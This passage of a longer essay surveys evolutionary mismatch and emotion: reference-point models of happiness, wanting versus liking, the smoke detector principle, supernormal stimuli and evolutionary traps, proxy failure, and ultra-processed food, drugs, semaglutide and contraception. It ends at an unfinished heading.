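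In a rich year, when the groves yield 31 and 30 kilograms, a mark of 10.5 would be useless because she would pass it every day at either grove. The mark has to move with whatever predicts how well she could do. If conditions change slowly, her own last harvest is a good predictor. If she and her neighbours have the same weather, their average harvest shows how good the year is. When both are true, the best reference point is

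ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁),

where *y* is her harvest, ȳ is the neighbours' average and *t* is the year. In the following example all harvests were 10 in the year before the table begins.

| Year | Her harvest | Neighbours' average | Reference point | Her harvest minus the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

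Her neighbours' success makes her less happy and her own makes her happier, but each effect lasts only a year. The idea that she gets used to her neighbours' success is less familiar than the idea that she gets used to her own, and it makes the model easier to test. The model predicts that a man whose neighbour has always been richer will mind less than a man whose neighbour has just become richer than him.

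In this model, someone who already makes the best choices can exceed the reference point only by luck, so her average happiness is the same in every period, however much she has achieved. A person who works hard, succeeds and is soon dissatisfied again may therefore have feelings that work as they did in the ancestral environment. Rayo and Becker think that modern life has left people badly adapted in many ways, but their explanation of fading satisfaction doesn't depend on this mismatch.

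Habituation and envy were well known before this model, so deriving them from it supports it only modestly. The all-or-nothing rule is also unrealistic. Rayo and Becker show that if feelings increasingly strain the body as they become more extreme, rather than being impossible beyond a limit, happiness follows a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest near the reference point. More important for Tegmark's argument, Rayo and Becker assume a single scale. The model's "output" already combines wealth, health, sex and the welfare of friends and kin, and they don't explain how these became comparable. Tegmark's sixth step leaves open whether such a common quantity exists.

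### Expecting more than one gets

People who know that a good year will raise their reference point for the next one have a reason to hold back. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may be unaware of the adjustment. They also mention a safer design, in which the reference point depends on what a person could have achieved rather than what she did achieve, so she gains nothing by holding back.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that failing to foresee the adjustment can be an advantage. They begin with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people who imagine living in California expect to be much happier there, mostly because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than other people. Psychologists call the utility that guides a choice *decision utility* and the satisfaction that follows *experienced utility*. Many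 conclude that people would choose better if they went by experienced utility.

Robson and Samuelson use the same limits on happiness and perception as Rayo and Becker, but the person now makes two choices, and the first affects what she should do later. Before the first choice, expecting a bad decision to make her unhappy is useful to her. Once she has made it, her feelings are more useful if they help her do as well as possible from her new position, so the reference point moves. Her happiness then depends on how the second period turns out compared with what was possible in it. If she had known this in advance, she would have had less reason to take care over the first choice.

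One of their examples can be worked out with simple numbers. A young man decides how much effort *x*, from 0 to 1, to put into learning a skill. The effort costs him *x*² in fitness at the time and, if the loss carries over in full, *x*² again later, because he starts the second period in worse condition. The skill will bring him 2*x*. His total is

2x − 2x²,

which is highest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. A man who doesn't foresee any change in his feelings chooses this amount. A man who does foresee it realises that his standard will adjust to his poor condition, so the cost won't make him any less happy later. He therefore considers only the benefit of 2*x*, chooses *x* = 1 and ends up with a total of 0.

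In this model, people who chose by their future satisfaction would look extremely patient and would have lower fitness. Robson and Samuelson don't treat this as a reason to ignore future satisfaction, since they see no moral duty to maximise fitness. The mistake about California may also have a simpler cause, such as the question making people think about sunshine. The model shows that selection need not remove such mistakes, but it can't show that selection produced this one.

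In *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, Gao and Edelman (2016) tested several designs for happiness by having them compete in a computer simulation. In each run, 400 foragers searched a grid for food, and the half that did best passed on their settings. When food was scarce and scattered, the most successful foragers gave 20 per cent of the direct weight to how well things were going at the moment and 80 per cent to their longer-term contentment. When food was abundant and grew in patches, a weight of 90 per cent on the present did best. Foragers that responded more to improvements than to setbacks won in all four environments, but they lost once 70 per cent of the items were poisonous.

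The results for envy are harder to use. In the experiment, foragers that gave more weight to comparison with others did better when food was scarce, but the paper's abstract states the opposite. The simulations also don't test Rayo and Becker's main idea, because no forager had a fixed standard for comparison. Each took bolder action when its motivation exceeded an average of its own past motivation. The simulations do suggest that no single design for happiness is best everywhere, and that a design may suit an environment without making the forager content.

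### Wanting without liking

Robson and Samuelson treat decision utility as anticipated pleasure. Brain experiments suggest a deeper division between *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, produced pleasure. Berridge did too, until his experiments on rats failed to confirm it.

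The experiments relied on facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats do much the same. Researchers can put a solution directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat can taste it without having to want it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats in which a nerve poison had destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of the brain that were thought to produce the pleasure. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But they still licked their lips as much as healthy rats when they were given a sweet solution.

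The licking is unlikely to have been only a reflex that survived the damage. The rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, gaping at it after they were trained to avoid it, and they showed more pleasure than usual when given a different drug that makes food taste better. In the opposite experiment, electrical stimulation that released dopamine made rats eat eagerly without any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

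Liking depends on other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids, and on much smaller areas. Berridge and colleagues found several "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where tiny injections of opioid-like drugs doubled or tripled the signs of pleasure. The same injections just outside a hotspot often made the rats want food more without liking it more. Berridge suggests that this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

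Much of the later evidence from people is consistent with this. Drugs that block dopamine reduced how much volunteers said they wanted a reward, but not how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about seeking such things. Conversely, at least 15 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take newer drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly develop compulsive urges to gamble, shop or pursue sex, apparently without enjoying these activities more. The urges usually weaken when doctors reduce the dose.

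Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, tried to reproduce the animal experiments more closely. They gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn either chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, while electrodes recorded the muscles used in smiling and frowning. For the milk, people on the dopamine blocker squeezed about 7 per cent less hard than the placebo group, and people on the opioid blocker about 8 per cent less hard. Neither drug reduced effort for the stroking.

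The results for pleasure were weaker. Neither drug changed people's ratings of how much they wanted or liked the rewards. Volunteers on the opioid blocker smiled less at the rewards they liked, as the theory predicts, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The unchanged ratings are also somewhat surprising, because *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* reports consistent evidence that blocking opioids makes people enjoy food less. The review also notes that nobody yet knows whether the human brain has hotspots like those of rats.

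*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, holds that wanting normally follows the value of a reward and departs from it mostly when illness or an experimenter interferes with dopamine. The effects of brain damage and strong drugs show that wanting and liking can separate, but they don't show how often this happens in healthy people or happened among their ancestors. Still, the evidence removes one reason for thinking that a desire whose fulfilment disappoints must be a modern malfunction. A desire for food could raise fitness by making an animal look for food and eat it, even if the animal enjoyed the meal less than it expected.

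### False alarms

Pain and fear can also look excessive while working well. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares them to a smoke detector, which most people keep even though it goes off when they burn the toast. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, puts the reasoning into a formula. Let C_R be the cost of a defensive response, C_D the cost of the harm if there is danger and no response, and *p* the probability of danger. If the response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever

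p × C_D > C_R, or equivalently p > C_R / C_D.

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise in the grass. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 per cent. Suppose it hears a thousand such noises, and a lion is behind 20 of them. Running every time uses 100,000 calories, whereas never running does harm equivalent to losing 200,000. The animal therefore does better to run every time, even though there is no lion on 980 of those occasions.

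Nesse's figure of 99 per cent false alarms is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. The animal will also run from noises that are much more likely to be lions. If half of its alarms carry a 1 per cent chance of a lion and the other half a 39 per cent chance, 80 per cent of all its alarms will be false. The threshold also depends on how well running works. If running only halved the expected harm, the animal should run only if the probability of a lion was above 2 per cent. Better information would reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

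The principle helps to explain why doctors can often relieve pain without doing harm. Much pain occurs when no damage was going to happen, or is stronger than the damage requires. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) describes the harm that too little pain can do. People born unable to feel pain gradually injure their skin and joints, and they tend to die early. Some of this damage comes from sitting or standing still, because they lack the slight discomfort that makes other people shift their weight. People with leprosy who have lost feeling in their fingers can burn them to the bone with cigarettes. Even ordinary painkillers can do harm, since the joints of patients with osteoarthritis tend to deteriorate faster when they take anti-inflammatory drugs.

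The smoke detector principle doesn't explain all pain, however. Repeated injury makes the body more sensitive, which is useful if the injuries happened because it wasn't protecting itself well enough. But greater sensitivity also produces more pain, which can increase sensitivity further. Nesse and Schulkin think this loop may cause some chronic pain, in which case the pain is a malfunction rather than a precaution. They also consider modern causes, such as long hours of sitting and the routine use of painkillers, and say that studies of chronic pain among hunter-gatherers would help test these explanations.

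Anxiety sets how easily an animal's defences are triggered, and too little of it is dangerous too. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with a low tendency to anxiety survive less well in the long run than people with a moderate one, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults. About 15 per cent of people worldwide have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, but that figure doesn't show how often their anxiety exceeds the level that is best for fitness. Doctors call anxiety excessive when it causes suffering or interferes with someone's life, whether or not it reduces fitness.

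*Evolutionary psychiatry* attributes needless anxiety partly to the smoke detector principle and partly to a modern world that is much safer than the ancestral one. Both causes can operate at once, and they are hard to tell apart by counting false alarms. Suppose lions become ten times rarer, so that only 2 of the thousand noises come from a lion, and the animal still runs from all of them. The share of false alarms rises from 98 to 99.8 per cent, which few observers would notice. But running still uses 100,000 calories and now prevents a loss of only 20,000, so the fear has gone from useful to harmful. To find a mismatch, one has to compare the dangers and the drawbacks of responding to them today with those in the environment where the fear evolved. Fading pleasures and disappointing desires require the same comparison, because they too could have been common when they served fitness.

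## How a feeling stops tracking fitness

A mouse on an island without cats still has whatever mechanisms its ancestors evolved to escape them. Those mechanisms no longer save any mice, but the mouse is better off because there are no cats. Researchers disagree about whether to call this an evolutionary mismatch.

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a mismatch as a harmful consequence of a trait that evolved in one environment and now operates in another. The harm can be to fitness or to well-being, so a disease of old age can qualify even if it hardly affects how many children people have.

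The alternative is to define mismatch by function. A trait's *selected effect*, or biological function, is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A mismatch is then any change of environment that prevents or impairs a trait's selected effect, whether or not anyone suffers. Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, hold that researchers need no evidence of harm to show that a mechanism is receiving inputs it did not evolve to process. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, also define mismatch by interference with function. On this view the mouse does have a mismatch, even though it is pleasant.

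The two definitions classify soda differently. Diet soda is a mismatch by the functional definition, even if it makes the drinker healthier, because the liking for sweet things fails to produce its selected effect. Sugary soda can cause obesity and diabetes, which is enough to make it a mismatch for Lloyd and colleagues. But it delivers the energy that made a liking for sweetness useful, so it is a mismatch by the functional definition only if the liking also evolved to keep people from taking in too much. Our ancestors may have found so little honey and ripe fruit that selection never favored an upper limit. In that case, the clearer mismatch is in the metabolism. Li and colleagues point out that the body's mechanisms for handling sugar did not evolve to cope with such large amounts repeatedly.

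The functional definition of mismatch separates three questions: whether a feeling still does what it was selected for, whether it now lowers fitness, and whether it makes someone's life worse. Under this definition, mismatches are extremely common, and they include cases that nobody considers a problem. For example, people with central heating have very little need to shiver.

### Four kinds of failure

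A trait can fail to produce the effect it was selected for because it never develops properly. Children who spend their days indoors looking at nearby things are more likely to become short-sighted. In a trial by Mingguang He and colleagues (2015), some primary schools in Guangzhou, China, added a 40-minute outdoor class to every school day. After three years, 30 per cent of pupils at these schools had become short-sighted, compared with almost 40 per cent at the other schools. The trial couldn't separate the effect of looking at distant objects from the effect of bright light.

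Other traits develop normally but have no effect. Pale peppered moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees in England until pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The moths' colouring hadn't changed, but it no longer hid them.

Feelings mostly fail in two further ways. In the first, which can be called *misrepresentation*, an animal's senses or brain misidentify what is in front of it. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described a mallard drake raised by geese alongside other mallards. It flocked with mallards but courted geese, because young mallards learn from their mother what a mate looks like. Saccharin is another example, since the taste system responds to it as if it were sugar. Pornography similarly triggers sexual arousal although there is no partner. The viewer knows this, but the mistake occurs in mechanisms that his beliefs don't control.

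In the other kind of failure, a *wrong response*, the animal identifies everything correctly, but its response no longer brings the usual result. A couple using contraception are right to recognize each other as partners, but sex usually won't lead to pregnancy. Someone eating sweets is also right to detect sugar. If sweets are a mismatch at all, it is because eating as much sugar as possible is no longer a good response to finding some.

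Real cases don't always fit a single category. Yong and colleagues treat migrating birds that fly into windows as an example of normal behaviour with a bad result, but one could equally say that the birds fail to detect the glass.

A common human example is that people fear snakes but not cars. There is good evidence for some inherited readiness to fear snakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or flowers. The monkeys learned to fear the toy snake but not the flowers. In a city without snakes, this readiness is like the mouse's defences against cats where there are no cats.

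The missing fear of cars is harder to classify. If fear evolved to detect danger in general, then it misrepresents a fast car as harmless. If people instead have several narrower mechanisms, for snakes, heights and large animals, these may all be working as they always did. People would then lack a mechanism for cars, which isn't a mismatch because there is no existing trait to be mismatched. The contrast between snakes and cars is also easy to exaggerate. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebites kill between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year, against about 1.2 million for road traffic, so a fear of snakes is still very useful in many farming districts. People also learn about modern dangers. Elaine Fox and colleagues found in 2007 that volunteers picked out pictures of guns as quickly as pictures of snakes.

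| Case | What has changed | A mismatch if harm is required? | A mismatch if loss of function is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet soda | Sweetness comes without energy | Not if the drinker is well fed | Yes |
| Sugary soda | Energy is cheap and unlimited | Yes, if it damages health | Only if the liking for sweetness evolved to limit intake too |
| Pornography | Images replace a partner | Depends on its effects on the viewer | Yes |
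| No fear of cars | A new danger triggers no alarm | Yes, if people get hurt as a result | Only if fear evolved to detect danger in general |
| Mouse without cats | The danger has gone | No | Yes |

### Exaggerated signals and traps

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1950 the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported experiments that offered the chicks models instead. A thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Ethologists call the rod and the giant egg *supernormal stimuli*, meaning exaggerated or artificial cues that trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does.

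These preferences persist because selection can only remove mistakes that ancestors had the chance to make. Gull nests never contained red rods, so a chick that pecked hardest at the thinnest, reddest object would nearly always have pecked at a bill. Having no upper limit on this preference therefore did not reduce the chick's fitness.

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported an accidental example from Western Australia. Male jewel beetles were trying to mate with beer bottles discarded by a road. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female but much larger, and small bumps near the base reflected light much as the dimples on her wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. The males stayed until someone removed them, and one stayed even while ants bit its exposed genitals. Gwynne and Rentz saw six beetles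 on bottles but never offered them a choice between a bottle and a female. Their observations therefore don't establish the common claim, made by Yong and colleagues among others, that males are more attracted to the bottles than to actual females.

The evidence is much better for aquatic insects and solar panels, which Lloyd and colleagues use as their model of a well-tested mismatch. Insects that lay their eggs in water find it partly by the polarised light that its surface reflects. Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that light reflected from solar panels is polarised even more strongly than light from water. In choice experiments, several species preferred the panels and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs die. When the researchers added white borders that don't polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

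Some invented numbers show how much the preference matters. Let *a* be the share of all shiny surfaces in a district that are panels, and *w* the attractiveness of a square metre of panel relative to a square metre of water. The share of insects that lay their eggs on panels is then

aw / (aw + 1 − a).

Suppose that panels make up a tenth of the shiny surfaces. Insects that couldn't tell panels from water would have *w* = 1, and 10 per cent of them would lose their eggs. If panels are three times as attractive as water, the loss rises to 25 per cent, so most of the harm comes from the preference rather than the presence of panels. Borders that make the panels a tenth as attractive reduce the loss to about 3 per cent.

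Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*. A sudden change, usually made by humans, breaks the link between a cue and the outcome that used to follow it (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002, *Ecological and evolutionary traps*). When the trap affects where an animal chooses to live, it is called an *ecological trap*. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness because it now has the cues that used to accompany the best one. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, find the sea by heading for the light reflected from the water, and the lamps of beach houses lead them inland to their deaths. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trapped population can die out if it becomes too small before it adapts, although Fletcher et al. (2012) argue that rapid evolution may save many populations.

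### When someone gains from the failure

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats and accepted a tail as proof. People started cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed. Yohan John and colleagues open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) with this example of what they call *proxy failure*. They describe a system with three parts: a regulator that has a goal, a proxy that stands in for the goal because the regulator can't measure it directly, and agents that benefit from scoring well on the proxy. The more pressure the agents are under to score well, the more they will find ways to do so that don't serve the goal.

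Porch lights mislead turtles by accident. Nobody installs them to attract turtles or benefits when turtles come, so there is no reason to expect the lights to become more misleading over time. When another animal or a person benefits from the response, however, the gap between cue and outcome tends to grow. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and Li and colleagues cite the loud begging calls that get cuckoo chicks more food than the host's own young. These calls evolved without any planning, because chicks that begged more effectively got more food and left more descendants. People sometimes exploit a cue on purpose. Robertson et al. (2017) recommend evolutionary traps for pest control because a well-chosen cue attracts one species and leaves others alone.

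Li and colleagues call a mismatch "hijacked" when an animal prefers a new stimulus to the one its mechanism evolved to process. Their definition doesn't require anyone to intend this, although the word suggests it. Solar panels, for example, hijack insects by accident.

Food companies are more like the cuckoo. Suppose that a manufacturer can spend ten cents on each snack, divided between taste and nutrients, and that customers choose by taste alone. A company that spends six cents on taste will lose its customers to one that spends seven, which will lose them to one that spends eight, until no money goes to nutrients. This can happen even if nobody in the industry understands why people like sugar and fat. In reality, customers also read labels, and governments tax or restrict some products. Companies then look for recipes that satisfy the new rules and still sell. John and colleagues compare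 this race to a treadmill.

A company can exploit a proxy without cheating its customers. Diet soda makers exploit a taste for sugar, but they give their customers the calorie-free drink they want.

### What a sound claim must show

People can blame almost anything unpleasant about modern life on a mismatch. *Evolutionary Psychology's Next Challenge*, by Li, Yong and van Vugt, lists diabetes, depression, low fertility and even problems of sustainability as examples. Critics often dismiss such explanations as "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots.

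Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, which is how every hypothesis starts. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made in 1979, that biologists accepted a story because it was plausible and, when it failed, replaced it with another of the same kind. To answer them, a researcher has to say in advance what would count against a particular claim.

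To show that a trait has stopped working because its environment changed, researchers need to identify the trait's selected effect and show how the trait used to produce it. They also need to identify which feature of the environment changed, since "modern life" is too vague to test, and show that this change, rather than something else that happened at the same time, stops the trait from working. Any claim of harm needs separate evidence. The research on solar panels meets all three requirements. Attraction to polarised light leads insects to water, and water still exists, so researchers can watch the trait succeed. They also know which feature misleads the insects, and when they altered it, the attraction nearly disappeared.

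Human cases are rarely so clear. Some mothers become depressed after giving birth, and Li and colleagues describe two evolutionary explanations. One is a mismatch with modern life, in which mothers often have less help from relatives, get less sunshine and exercise, and breastfeed less. These changes may all increase inflammation and trigger a response that evolved for illness and stress. The other is that the depression is an adaptation that reduces a mother's investment in her baby when conditions are bad, for instance when she has no support or the baby is unwell. Both explanations predict more depression among mothers without support, and Li and colleagues report that the correlations found so far agree with both, so such evidence can't establish either.

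In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) propose similar tests for diseases. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment, it should depend on an identifiable difference between the environments, and there should be a known mechanism in the body or the genes. Ideally, researchers would find a gene variant that past selection favoured but that is now harmful. Variants of the gene *APOL1*, for example, are common in Africa because they protect against infection with trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Among African Americans, who no longer face these parasites, the variants raise the risk of kidney disease.

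Lea and colleagues admit that only a handful of cases are this clear, but that isn't strong evidence against other mismatches. To detect a variant's effect, researchers must compare people who have it with people who don't, which is impossible if selection has spread the variant to everyone. The same problem arises when researchers test a universal human liking, such as the one for sweetness, by looking for people without it.

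Yong and colleagues concede that mismatch could become a "theory of everything" that explains nothing precisely. Their own review covers topics as varied as allergies, loneliness, cynicism and suicide. To reduce this risk, they derive more specific predictions, for example that large numbers of strangers and visible "likes" should make people feel more competitive, while a lack of greenery should mostly cause fatigue. These predictions are an improvement because they could turn out to be false. One prediction in this area has already failed. In a series of experiments that they cite, more natural surroundings improved people's mood and physiology as expected, but didn't make them more creative.

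They are less convincing when they suggest that practical use will help validate evolutionary theories. A park may calm people because it is quiet, and it would do so whatever landscape their ancestors lived in. A remedy supports a mismatch claim only if it works on the feature the claim identifies, as the white borders did. The literature is probably also biased towards mismatches. Yong and Kanazawa (2025) observe in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare* that researchers seldom mention cases where technology brings the environment closer to what people's adaptations need, although its inventors often intended this.

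### Food

In a small experiment, Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 people live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on minimally processed food. Half started with each diet. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed diet.

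The participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which counts against the obvious explanation that industrial food is a supernormal stimulus, as the red rod was for the gull chicks. If exaggerated taste had caused the extra eating, one would expect people to have reported enjoying the ultra-processed food more, though the trial didn't measure wanting separately from liking. Hall and colleagues found that people ate the ultra-processed meals faster. Excluding drinks, those meals also had more calories per gram, so people may have eaten too much before they felt full.

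Protein may explain part of the difference. The participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, as if they kept eating until they had enough. Protein supplied about 14 per cent of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6 per cent in the other, so getting the same amount from the ultra-processed diet takes 15.6/14 = 1.11 times as many calories. For someone who would otherwise eat 2,500 calories, that is about 280 more, a little over half of the difference. On this explanation, the appetite for protein works as it should, and people overeat because industrial food dilutes the protein with fat and starch.

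Later trials found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. In Japan, Shoko Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight men each diet for a week. The men ate about 800 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and chewed less. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and more realistic trial in England, in which 55 adults received each diet at home for eight weeks. This time both diets followed official guidelines on healthy eating. People lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Most of them had already been eating a lot of ultra-processed food, so a healthier version of it was an improvement, and processing itself seems to matter less than how manufacturers usually use it.

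These trials show that the kind of food on offer changes how much people eat, but not that our ancestors' food would have kept people healthy. To study that, researchers look at groups who still live more traditionally. Lea and colleagues report that heart disease is remarkably rare in groups that hunt, herd or farm for their own needs, and that their members get five to ten times as much physical activity as adults in industrial countries. These groups also differ from city dwellers in ancestry, medical care and many other ways, and they do not live exactly as our ancestors did.

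Comparisons within one population avoid some of these problems. In 2020 a team led by Amanda Lea published a study of more than a thousand Turkana adults in Kenya. The Turkana are traditionally nomadic herders who live largely on milk, meat and blood, but many have settled, and some have moved to cities. City dwellers did clearly worse on measures such as weight and blood pressure, partly because they ate more refined carbohydrates. Turkana who had given up herding but stayed in the countryside were about as healthy as the herders, so leaving the traditional life evidently did not harm people's health unless they also took up an urban one.

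People weren't assigned to the city at random, so those who moved may have differed from the start. But the study also bears on an older idea about how diet causes disease. Towards the end of the Second World War, a German blockade caused a famine in the Netherlands that lasted about seven months. People who were in the womb during the famine later had unusually high rates of diet-related disease. Hunger may simply have damaged them, or, as Lloyd and colleagues explain, scarcity before birth may have adjusted their metabolism for a lifetime of scarcity that never came. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, distinguish this kind of mismatch, between early and later life, from mismatches between a species and its past. If early adjustment to scarcity explained disease among the Turkana, people born in the countryside who moved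 to the city should be at the greatest risk. Instead, being born in a city made adult health worse wherever people later lived, and lifelong city dwellers were at the greatest risk. Lea and colleagues say that similar studies elsewhere have given mixed results.

Many Samoans carry a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that makes cells store more fat and use less energy. The variant shows signs of past selection, as one would expect if famines had favoured people who put on weight easily. It raises the risk of obesity by a factor of 1.3 but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes by a factor of 1.6, so its effects today are not simply harmful.

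The evidence for a mismatch between human bodies and modern food is strong, but the evidence for any particular mechanism is much weaker. A craving for sweetness is the common explanation, but it is only one candidate, and it wasn't the best one in the most careful trial. None of the researchers measured fitness, and a health problem such as a heart attack at 65 comes after most people have had all their children.

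### Drugs

Nesse and Berridge applied the idea of mismatch to drugs in a 1997 article in *Science*. Pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in human history. The brain normally responds to food or sex after the senses have identified it, but a drug acts directly on the brain's systems for wanting and liking, so it falsely signals a gain in fitness. Because these two systems are partly separate, a drug can keep increasing wanting after it has stopped giving pleasure. They add that drugs which block bad feelings can disable useful defences, although blocking these feelings is often safe.

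The explanation for drugs meets two of the requirements for a sound claim better than the one for sweetness. The change is specific, and researchers know in detail how cocaine or heroin acts on the brain. Critics mostly question whether drugs are new and whether a false signal is enough to explain addiction.

Roger Sullivan and Edward Hagen argued in 2002 that people have long consumed psychoactive plants. Nicotine and cocaine are poisons that plants evolved to deter the animals that eat them, so it is odd that people find them rewarding. Hagen and others have since suggested that people may have evolved to seek small doses because the poisons also harm parasites. Casey Roulette and colleagues (2014) tested this among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin who smoke heavily and often have intestinal worms. Among 206 men, those with more nicotine in their bodies had fewer worms. After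 treatment, heavier smokers were also less likely to be badly reinfected a year later.

This counts somewhat against Symons, who saw no reason to expect a hidden benefit from smoking among the Efe, another group of Central African hunter-gatherers, but it falls well short of proving him wrong. Heavy smokers may differ from other men in ways that protect them from worms, and even if smoking does protect them, it doesn't follow that people like nicotine for that reason. Tobacco came to Africa only a few centuries ago, so any adaptation must have evolved in response to other plants.

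Alcohol is not new either. In 2015, Matthew Carrigan and colleagues reconstructed ancient versions of a digestive enzyme and reported that a single mutation about ten million years ago made it some forty times better at breaking down alcohol. The ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas were probably eating fermented fruit from the ground. But fallen fruit contains little alcohol, and people can't consume it as quickly as they can a bottled drink. Nesse and Berridge limited their claim to pure drugs and direct routes of administration, so the long history of exposure to weaker drugs narrows the claim's scope but doesn't refute it.

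The other, more serious criticism is that most people who try drugs do not become dependent on them, as we would expect if drugs worked simply by giving a false signal stronger than any natural one. James Anthony and colleagues estimated in 1994 that 32 per cent of Americans who had ever used tobacco became dependent on it at some point. The figure was 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine and 15 per cent for alcohol. Drugs are not always the more attractive reward, either. When Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between an injection of cocaine and a drink containing the common sweetener saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Both rewards are false signals in Nesse and Berridge's sense.

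The false signal explains why drugs can be rewarding even though they do the user no good. Whether a person becomes addicted also depends on their genes, their circumstances and the alternatives available to them.

### Changing the drive itself

Lloyd and colleagues list several ways to deal with a mismatch. People can remove the tempting option, as Horváth's team did for the insects, or add a less harmful one, such as an artificial sweetener. They can also rely on willpower, but it has usually failed by the time anyone looks for a remedy. Finally, they can alter the organism so that it no longer prefers the bad option.

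The last of these was the least practical for food until the recent arrival of new appetite-reducing drugs. Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave it to 30 people with obesity for twelve weeks. When they could eat freely, they took in 24 per cent fewer calories over the day than after twelve weeks on a placebo. They were also less hungry, had fewer cravings and were less drawn to fatty foods. In a much larger trial by John Wilding and colleagues (2021), people on semaglutide lost 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2 per cent on a placebo.

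Semaglutide makes food less attractive to these patients, though the supermarket and their knowledge of nutrition stay the same. The drinker of Tegmark's diet soda satisfies a craving while avoiding its usual consequence. Someone who takes semaglutide goes further and decides she would rather not have the craving. The drug doesn't restore any link between hunger and fitness. It just reduces hunger, and only while she takes it. A year after participants in Wilding's trial stopped the treatment, they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

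## Sex, contraception and small families

Semaglutide weakens appetite, whereas contraception leaves sexual desire intact and prevents pregnancy. A couple who use contraception can fall in love, enjoy sex and stay together for fifty years without having a child. Whether they have one depends on whether their other feelings are strong enough to make them stop using contraception.

### The feelings that used to produce children

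Sexual desire led our ancestors to conceive. Attachment to a partner kept many couples together while their child was small, and tenderness towards infants made adults feed and protect them. Concern for status made people compete for respect and resources, which helped them attract partners and support families. Some people presumably also longed for a child before they had one, though it is less clear how much this increased births.

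Contraception directly breaks only the link between sex and conception, but it also indirectly affects parental love. An economics blog, Econlib (2010), quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who wrote that natural selection mainly made people love sex and then love the babies that came of it. They did not need to look forward to loving a child, because the child usually came anyway. With contraception, a couple has to want a child first. Someone who would adore her children may therefore never have any, because that love begins only once she has them.

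A later Econlib post objects that sex without reproduction has been possible ever since people worked out where babies come from. If so, selection had a long time to favour people who wanted children as well as sex. But this selection would have been weak if early methods of preventing births were unreliable or people seldom used them, because a wish for children would then have had little effect on how many they had.

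### Is there a separate desire for children?

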